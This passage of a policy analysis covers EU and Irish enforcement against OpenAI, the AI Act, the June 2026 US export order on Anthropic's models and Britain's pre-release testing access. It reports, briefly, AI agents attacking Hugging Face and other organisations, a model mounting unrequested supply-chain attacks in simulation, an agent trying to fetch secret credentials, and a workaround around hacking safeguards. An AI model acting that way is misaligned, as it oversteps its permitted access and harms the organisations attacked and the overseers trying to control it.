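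The law firm ADVANT Nctm gives a less alarming account in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presuming that the Irish regulator will now deal with the alleged breaches. The Board's opinion supports this to some extent, because it provides for transferred cases to continue, which would make little sense if the new authority had no power over them. But the judge never explained where Ireland's power over past conduct would come from. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the point if a national court referred it. No Italian appeal had been reported by early December 2026, and no Irish decision about ChatGPT's launch appears to have been published.

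The Italian fine was the only one a European regulator had imposed over the launch of a generative AI product. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante had removed the decision from its website.

### What OpenAI gained and lost in Dublin

OpenAI escaped the €15 million fine, but dealing with one regulator instead of 30 was a more lasting gain. The Irish regulator also does much of its work with AI companies through consultation. Companies usually volunteer to show it a product before launch, and it asks questions and makes recommendations without certifying that the product is lawful. It can also ask for a pause or use urgent powers. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) reports that the regulator discussed about 180 AI products with companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta from 2021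 to 2025. It made recommendations on 59% of AI launches in 2024 and 2025, and its involvement did not delay the launch of 95% of products.

The 95% figure could mean that the Irish regulator is lenient, or that companies fix problems early enough to avoid delay. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, partly fits the second explanation. Before its EU launch in July 2025, the regulator reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment, asked for a technical demonstration and got the company to give users clearer information, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The changes were modest, and the Garante had demanded more in 2023 and 2024.

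Critics have long called the Irish regulator soft on American companies. The campaign group noyb, which often litigates against the regulator, claims that it has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large firms. PPC Land noted that billions of euros in fines are under appeal. But Ireland had also imposed about €2.8 billion in fines by 2024, more than any other EU country, and it fined TikTok €530 million in 2025. Other regulators can also press it to impose higher fines. When several objected to its draft decision on WhatsApp, the Board required a higher fine, which Ireland set at €225 million in 2021.

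OpenAI therefore replaced many small risks with one that could be much larger, because an Irish decision can cover the company's conduct in all 30 countries. In February 2026, for example, the Data Protection Commission began investigating X on behalf of the whole area after reports that X's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. On 4 December the regulator disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been talking to several companies for which it is the lead regulator about AI agents and the training of their models.

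OpenAI also has to keep decision-makers in Ireland to remain under the Irish regulator. It employed more than 120 people there in October 2026 and planned to hire 450 more. It has leased 88,000 square feet in Dublin's Docklands and was due to start moving in that December. Most of the new jobs are not in research. They include engineers who work with customers, privacy engineers and sales staff. The "applied AI lab" that OpenAI announced in October will help customers build on its existing models. If OpenAI left Ireland without settling elsewhere in the EU, every national regulator could act against it again, so it has a reason to stay in Ireland that it does not have in London.

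Anthropic has also made an Irish subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland, responsible for European users' data under its privacy policy. Anthropic did not open its Claude chatbot to EU consumers until May 2024, so it never went through a period like OpenAI's first year there, when OpenAI had a popular product on sale and any EU country's regulator could act.

An independent regulator holds the power that comes with these offices, and Irish ministers cannot order it to open or drop a case. But ministers appoint its commissioners, and they have an interest in keeping the companies happy because Ireland gets a large share of its corporate tax from them. For that reason, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland to step back from digital laws when it took over the rotating presidency of the EU's council of ministers in the second half of 2026, Stan reported.

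### The AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the Union

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks.

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint, in writing, a person or firm in the EU as its authorised representative before it puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative checks that the required documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. It must give up the role, and tell the Commission why, if it thinks the provider is breaking the law. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the Act treats the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. An Irish subsidiary can act as representative,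 as can a law firm in Tallinn. The choice doesn't affect who supervises the company, because the Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models throughout the EU.

The Commission exercises that power through its AI Office in Brussels. The AI Office also oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one such system, so Irish officials have much less to do with it under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Developers' duties, which began in August 2025, include documenting their models and respecting copyright. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk and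 impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a company for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A local office could still help the Commission collect a fine. Courts in EU countries can enforce the Commission's fines against property on their territory, while an American court would probably refuse to. Irish courts could enforce a fine against OpenAI's Dublin lease and bank accounts. Courts in EU countries could also enforce it against the money that European customers owe the company, which is probably worth much more and doesn't depend on the company having an office there.

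### The first requests for information

On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests. One set asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents that summer. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI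 et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), an article on the small French site KultureGeek.

Some reports in October already called this an investigation. In December a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the answers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. By early December the Commission had not announced any.

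The main legal dispute is whether these incidents fall under the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That argument is strained, because the exemption depends on whether a company has put the model on the market, and a break-in does not amount to a sale.

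The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on models that the companies were already selling in the EU. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as the risks of their use. The companies could still object that the Commission had no power in July to fine them. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic has an office in Dublin makes no difference to this dispute.

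### Altman's warning about leaving Europe

In London in May 2023, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft would class ChatGPT and the model behind it as "high-risk", a category with heavy obligations. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

OpenAI stayed in the EU and opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. It also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as did Anthropic and Google, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The law also changed in OpenAI's favour, as the final Act, passed in 2024, gave general-purpose models their own, mostly lighter duties instead of classing them all as high-risk.

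Altman's warning may have contributed to that change, but two other explanations are at least as good. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had been lobbying EU officials on the same point since 2022, well before the warning. France, Germany and Italy also pushed for lighter rules in late 2023, when France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The warning was also hard to believe, because leaving would have meant giving up hundreds of millions of potential customers, and OpenAI had just met a regulator's conditions to resume service in Italy.

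### The largest possible fine and the cost of an office

The maximum fine under the AI Act gives some idea of how much more the EU market can matter to a developer than an office does. The limit is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion, and 3 per cent of that is $1.95 billion.

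Anthropic has not published the rent on its 800-seat, 158,000-square-foot London building. Blick's estimate for the company's Zurich office works out at 800 francs per square metre a year. At that rate, the London building would cost about 11.7 million francs a year, or roughly $15 million. The London rent may well be higher. At £150 per square foot, an assumed figure that is high for the area around Euston, it would be £23.7 million a year, or about $32 million. A fine of $1.95 billion would equal about 60 years of rent at that higher rate.

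The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum, because it must consider how serious a breach is and how long it lasted. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and allows fines of up to 6% of turnover. Even a fine of that size would exceed several years' rent in London, and closing the London or Dublin office would not reduce it.

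The $1.95 billion figure is also flawed because it is based on a run rate, not turnover. A run rate takes the revenue from a short recent period, usually a month, and scales it up to a year, so Anthropic's $65 billion means it was taking in about $5.4 billion a month. Turnover is what a company earned over a whole financial year, and the Act uses the year before the fine. If Anthropic's monthly revenue had risen in equal steps from $1 billion in January to $5.4 billion in July, its July run rate would be $65 billion, but it would have earned only about $22 billion in those seven months.

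A fine in 2026 would have been based on Anthropic's 2025 turnover. The company's annualized revenue was reportedly about $9 billion at the end of 2025, after rapid growth, so its turnover for the year was lower and the maximum fine would have been under $270 million. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December 2026, so any fine would almost certainly come in 2027 or later and be based on a much higher turnover.

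## The June 2026 American export order and foreign staff

On 12 June 2026 a single letter from the American government led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. The letter barred foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees, so it also applied to the company's staff in London and Zurich. The European Commission, by contrast, has to follow a set procedure before it can restrict the sale of a model.

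### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive cyber security work.

In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern.

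The order took effect at once, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The letter did not require a full shutdown, and Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. The government may have been exempt from the suspension. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using the company's most advanced models.

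### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials separately told Anthropic that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a finding that came from researchers at Amazon. An official told Axios that the restrictions would last until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

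The order's nationality rule makes some sense as a defense against foreign spies, but less as a response to a flaw in the safeguards, which would be just as useful to an American criminal.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses, which other models on sale could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop all new frontier model releases. According to the administration's much more serious account, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

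Both sides had an interest in their version. The department let Fable 5 return after Anthropic added a filter that, by the company's account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This favours Anthropic's version, since a flaw that exposed everything would probably have needed a bigger repair. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may also have contributed to the order, which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly linked to his earlier decision to drop the company as a supplier.

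### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer. The letter removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, "or to Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

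| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public | Selected partners | No restriction |
| 12 to 26 June | Suspended | Suspended | Barred from both |
| 26 to 30 June | Suspended | Approved American organisations | Allowed Mythos 5 only |
| From 1 July | Public | Approved American organisations, with talks about foreign partners | Restriction lifted |

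For four days, then, the rules let a foreign employee use the version with fewer safeguards but not the version with more.

In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick had also reserved the right to revise the terms if circumstances changed.

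OpenAI received no such letter, but it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that OpenAI did this on the day Anthropic's staff regained access to Mythos 5.

### Deemed exports and foreign persons

Under American export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. The country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an Indian engineer who has since become British counts as British. For most technologies that makes a large difference, because many exports to Britain need no licence, but it made no difference in June because the letter covered every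 country.

The term "foreign person" excludes American citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum. Several press reports got this wrong. The American Bazaar wrote that the order limited access to "U.S. citizens", and Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* used the phrase "US nationals". A French researcher in San Francisco could lawfully have kept using both models with a green card, but not with an H-1B visa.

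This distinction makes the order look less severe for a Californian headquarters than for an office abroad. Many foreign-born staff in San Francisco have lived in America long enough to hold a green card or an American passport. Very few employees in London or Zurich are likely to have either, so the order probably covered nearly everyone in those offices.

The order may even have covered American staff in London. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter restricted moving the models out of the country as well as releasing them to foreign nationals. If using a model from London counts as moving it to Britain, an American employee there needed a licence too. Anthropic described the order only as a ban on foreign nationals, which suggests that it did not read the letter this way.

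### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The main legal question about the order is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Toronto uses Claude, since the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that letting a foreign national use Fable 5 is probably not a deemed export. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and in 2016 the Commerce Department explained that possible access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Somebody who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. The essay also compares Fable 5 with ordinary software. The rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

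The law firm Mayer Brown reaches a similar view from the department's own record in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that officials already claim.

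Mayer Brown also questions the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted by Reuters said the department had never used it before. The other concerns military-intelligence users in named countries such as China and Russia, so it is hard to see how it could justify keeping a model from a hospital in Denmark.

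The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology if a rival can distill it, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic could not easily dismiss this argument, because it has often accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. But distillation takes great effort, and the law does not treat sharing object code as a release of the underlying technology merely because somebody could reverse-engineer it with great effort.

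Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on these arguments, and this probably left the court with little to decide.

The critics seem to have the better argument about customers, but their argument is much weaker for researchers. The Harvard Law Review essay treats employees who work directly with model weights as a separate case, because anyone who has the weights and the design has the whole model, and giving them access is probably a release. A court could therefore strike down the ban on foreign customers but leave in place the ban on a researcher in London who trains the model or studies its inner workings.

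### What staff in London and Zurich could work on

The order applied to Anthropic's overseas staff. The New York Times, cited by DW, observed that it could keep employees in Britain and Canada from using the models, and Daily Herald warned that the ban on foreign employees could upend work inside the company. The overseas staff's work during those 18 days can only be inferred from the terms of the letter and the jobs in each office.

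Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so most work could continue. Sales staff could move customers to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. A researcher studying how models deceive people could run the same experiments on an older model but could not find out whether the newest one behaved differently.

The Zurich researchers work mainly on training future models. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not cover a model still in development. But if the team was building on the weights of Mythos 5, or using Mythos 5 to prepare training material, that part of the work had to stop. Because violations could bring criminal penalties, a cautious company lawyer might have stopped more work than the letter required.

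The order could have slowed the safeguard repairs that officials were waiting for, although nobody has said publicly that it did. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch, and it spent much of the two weeks after the order training the new filter. Any foreign nationals among those staff could not access the model that needed the repairs.

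Anthropic could cope with the order for 18 days by giving urgent work to Americans and green-card holders in California. If the order had lasted a year, managers in San Francisco would have had good reason to stop assigning frontier work to London, and ambitious researchers in London would have had good reason to leave.

### The talks about a general rule

The government had considered restricting foreign researchers before it wrote to Anthropic. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that officials had floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the president's 2 June executive order on AI. The letter revived concern about such a ban. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told staff that the company had argued its case forcefully, according to The State of AI, citing another report by The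 Information.

On 1 July the Financial Times reported that officials were in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary standards for new models. According to Reuters, the standards would set out who could use a model in the United States and abroad. Reuters' summary does not mention employees, but such standards could easily determine which models a foreign researcher was allowed to work with.

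The 30 June lifting of the order applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not protect foreign staff when the next model came out. No general rule seems to have followed quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in early August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" and the lack of a consistent policy on American models. Their letter does not show whether the department issued a rule or a general licence for foreign staff that autumn. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes one more White House request to the companies, in September, but it related to access for British government testers, not to employees.

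A lasting system would probably resemble the one that chip makers and aerospace firms already use. The Just Security article describes their technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who may see what. An AI lab could check most employees only against official lists, vet those who use unreleased models more closely, and reserve the strictest vetting for the few who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards. If the work still needed a licence, the company would apply separately for each person and keep them off that work until it received a decision.

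Under such a system, the effect on staff would depend heavily on their nationality, because existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The system would also heavily burden safety research. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may produce controlled information, so the article predicts that labs will exclude some foreign staff from those tests in particular.

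British law would complicate this in a London office. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, so a researcher whose employer kept him off a project because of his Chinese passport could claim discrimination. The employer could not automatically rely on an American licensing rule as a defence in a British tribunal. American rules on defence technology already partly avoid this problem by letting some companies screen employees for close ties to particular countries, such as regular travel or business interests there, instead of excluding them because of their nationality.

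### Power to close off work, and the cost of using it

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that an AI developer's home state can withdraw its models from other countries within days, regardless of alliances. They focus mainly on businesses and public services that use the models for cyber defence. Under the June order, their point also applies to people who help make the models. Neither Britain nor Switzerland could have kept Anthropic's researchers working on Mythos 5, because the threatened penalties would have fallen on the company in the United States.

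Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption covering British nationals and companies, according to a New York Post story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). An American official told the newspaper that exempting any country would be "completely illogical". The exemption that restored foreign staff's access to Mythos 5 covered all of Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that it came out of the company's own negotiations. Having some 200 Anthropic staff in London does not seem to have won Britain special treatment.

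The order lasted less than three weeks, and some people in the industry thought labs could never work under such a rule. Semafor argued that a rule like this could make frontier models unprofitable or even illegal to develop, given how many foreigners work on them. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM who used to work in defence, said in *Anthropic dispute tests future of frontier AI access* that defence firms hire almost only American citizens because employing foreigners is so burdensome, which leaves them with fewer good candidates.

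The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group cited by Just Security, estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. This is the best-known figure for this dependence, but it overstates how many researchers the order could have affected because it includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who took a degree in another country. The companies do not publish how many of their employees are legally foreign persons.

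Dependence on foreign staff is only one explanation for the government's quick retreat. Anthropic had fixed the reported flaw and made promises that officials wanted. Customers had lost a product they were paying for, and more than 150 cyber-security experts had signed a letter asking for its return, according to NDTV. The government would have faced these pressures even if every Anthropic employee had been American. The dependence did matter in the earlier argument over the executive order, when companies objected specifically to restrictions on their foreign staff and the restrictions were dropped from the text.

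The evidence that the government has this power is stronger than the evidence that it could not keep using it. A ban on every foreign national is expensive, and the companies would fight it. A rule that covered only Chinese nationals, or only people who handle weights, would cost much less and could last for years. Anthropic or OpenAI could not avoid it by moving affected researchers to London, as they can with visa problems, because the export rules would still apply to the model there. To avoid the rule, those researchers would have to work for a company whose models were outside American control. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted in June that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go back to China (Fortune (2026)).

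## Britain's access to unreleased models, and its search for legal powers

AISI depends on developers' permission to test unreleased models, because no British law requires a company to show the government a model before selling it. In September 2026, three months after the American export order shut down two of Anthropic's models, a request from the White House put AISI's access in doubt. Ministers had put off a law on frontier models since 2024, but within weeks of the request they were asking Parliament for legal powers over AI incidents.

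### What the companies have promised

Pre-release access lets AISI find faults before criminals can exploit them, and AISI sometimes gets a version of the model that customers never see. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, using a version without the filters that normally block hacking requests. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other organisations rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The attacks took place in a simulation, but nobody had asked for them and the targets were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

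At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but hard to carry out. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

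The government has since signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. Anthropic's, from February 2025, is mostly about using AI in public services and the economy, though the company also agreed to keep evaluating models with AISI. OpenAI agreed in July 2025 to share more technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind signed its memorandum in December 2025, along with a research agreement to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI.

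The government's memorandum with OpenAI states that it is voluntary and not legally binding, and the other two are also non-binding statements of intent. None sets a deadline for handing over a model or a penalty for withholding one. They are still public promises that a company would be embarrassed to break. The companies also benefit, since AISI tests their models at public expense and can draw on the security services' knowledge of weapons and hacking, which private evaluators lack.

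### The White House request

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it could ask this "because they're American companies", as Stan relayed.

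Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the successor to one of the two models in the June order. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the American government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to Parliament that the institute did not have the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times in a month that Anthropic did not submit a model. The second apparently concerned Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

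Losing early access to Opus 5.5 hurt AISI less than losing access to Mythos 5.1. AISI's staff could still test Opus 5.5 as paying customers, though only after its release and with its safeguards in place. They could not buy Mythos 5.1. It was probably also the model they most needed to see, because Anthropic had built the previous Mythos with fewer safeguards than its public models.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* later said the Trump administration had "blocked" access for testers outside the United States. That is an overstatement, because the White House had made a request, not an order. But Anthropic had little reason to test whether it could refuse. In June it had withdrawn two products after a single letter, and when it got them back it had promised the government earlier access to its best models.

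The American official also said it had been policy for American testers to review every new frontier model first. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this, because American testers may have seen it before AISI did.

### The October reversal

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that AISI would keep its access. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) credited talks with the labs and the American government, including a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the UN General Assembly in New York. The Telegraph first reported the change and said that Narayan had lobbied for it, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

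Narayan told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is a Google model, and the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example does not show that either of those companies had resumed sending models. Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or what the terms of the arrangement were. American officials may still test each model first. That would leave AISI less time before a launch, but it would be consistent with both the White House's stated aim and Narayan's wording.

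He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had reason to be careful, because the White House could make the same request about the next model.

### Whether the London offices helped

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI five months after it confirmed a lease on a London building for about 800 people. This was a good test of whether a growing office gives a host government power over a company's decisions about its models, and in this case it did not. Britain could only have expressed disappointment, while the United States had shown in June what it could do to a company that displeased it.

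The offices might still have helped in the talks that followed, because ministers could have offered or withheld things that an expanding company wants. There is no public sign that they did, and Narayan mentioned neither leases nor jobs when he explained the result. Ministers were also in a poor position to make threats, because the government had spent the spring courting Anthropic and was coming to rely on the labs' products for its own defence. On the day he announced the renewed access, Narayan also extended a programme that uses frontier AI to protect government systems. Its two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

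Singapore got no priority access to unreleased models when Anthropic opened an office there. Britain's advantage over Singapore, Ireland and Switzerland is AISI, since none of them has a testing body on the same scale. A company may reasonably want AISI to examine its models whether or not it employs anyone in London.

The best evidence that location matters is the older case of Google DeepMind, the first lab to give AISI anything like early access. Its leaders lived in the same city as the officials asking for access, and former DeepMind staff had helped to build AISI. The newer offices of OpenAI and Anthropic had had far less time to give Britain such experts and contacts.

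### The bill that ministers kept postponing

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the government would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers. Keir Starmer's government delayed the bill several times, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, the Guardian reported in early 2025. Starmer had not introduced a frontier AI bill when Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister in 2026, and the government's AI update of 7 September did not list one.

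A law like the one Kyle described might not have helped much in September. If it had required developers to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, Anthropic could have obeyed both governments by continuing not to sell Mythos 5.1 there. The law would have applied to Opus 5.5, but it might have delayed the British launch until the Americans had finished. Britain would have gained the power to refuse a model, which is useful if the model is dangerous, but that power would not have let AISI examine a model that a company kept in its home country.

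### The clause of October 2026

The government turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, to protect their computer systems. It extends the rules to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate a supplier as "critical" if its failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

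Ministers introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* in November 2025 without any specific rules for AI, and members of both Houses tried to add some. Alex Sobel's amendment on *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* concerned emergencies in which an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a breach of important computer systems. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of digital services. According to the amendment paper, they wanted to find out whether ministers thought the definition already covered language models.

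Narayan said on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI systems that escape human control, and with near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. She also suspected that any duty to report incidents would fall only on the victims, meaning the operators of essential services.

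A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Published accounts of the amendment differ widely.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives a wider account, in which ministers would gain power over AI companies "located anywhere in the world". They could inspect the companies, test their platforms, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. A developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith thought this could happen even if the operator had built on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

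Those who describe what would trigger the power give a narrower account of it. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article from late November, Miller explains that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported a similar purpose, which was to understand how AI-related incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. It added that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Secondary legislation is detailed rules that ministers write under a power in an Act, which Parliament can usually reject but not change.

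Both accounts may be right, because a clause can give ministers wide powers in principle while the trigger and later rules keep them narrow in practice. The narrower account fits the bill's name and purpose and is a better guide to what the government meant to do in 2026, but Smith's better shows what a later government might do with the same words. Her complaint that Parliament had too little time to examine the clause therefore has some force, although she was wrong to expect that one day in October would be the only real chance, since MPs debated the bill again in late November. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

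Miller noted that many people see the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as the reason peers added AI agents to the bill. But if the trigger is an incident affecting services that the bill protects, that attack would count only if it disrupted a service such as a British hospital or power company, or one of their designated suppliers.

Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents and would gain from stricter rules, pointed to another gap in the bill, under which reporting near misses would be voluntary. HelmGuard found that one of its own agents had tried to fetch secret credentials from the company's live systems. Its defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident.

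The table sets the clause beside the voluntary agreements and the EU's AI Act.

| | Voluntary agreements | Clause in the cyber bill, as reported | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whenever the company agrees | After a loss of control of an AI agent; more widely on Smith's reading | When a developer puts a model on the EU market |
| What officials can obtain | Models before release, research and information | Information; on Smith's reading also inspections and tests | Information and access to models |
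| If the company refuses | Nothing | Sanctions | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, limits on sale |
| Does it depend on a local office? | No | No | No |

For serious breaches, the bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If ministers apply that scale to the AI clause, the British maximum would exceed the EU's.

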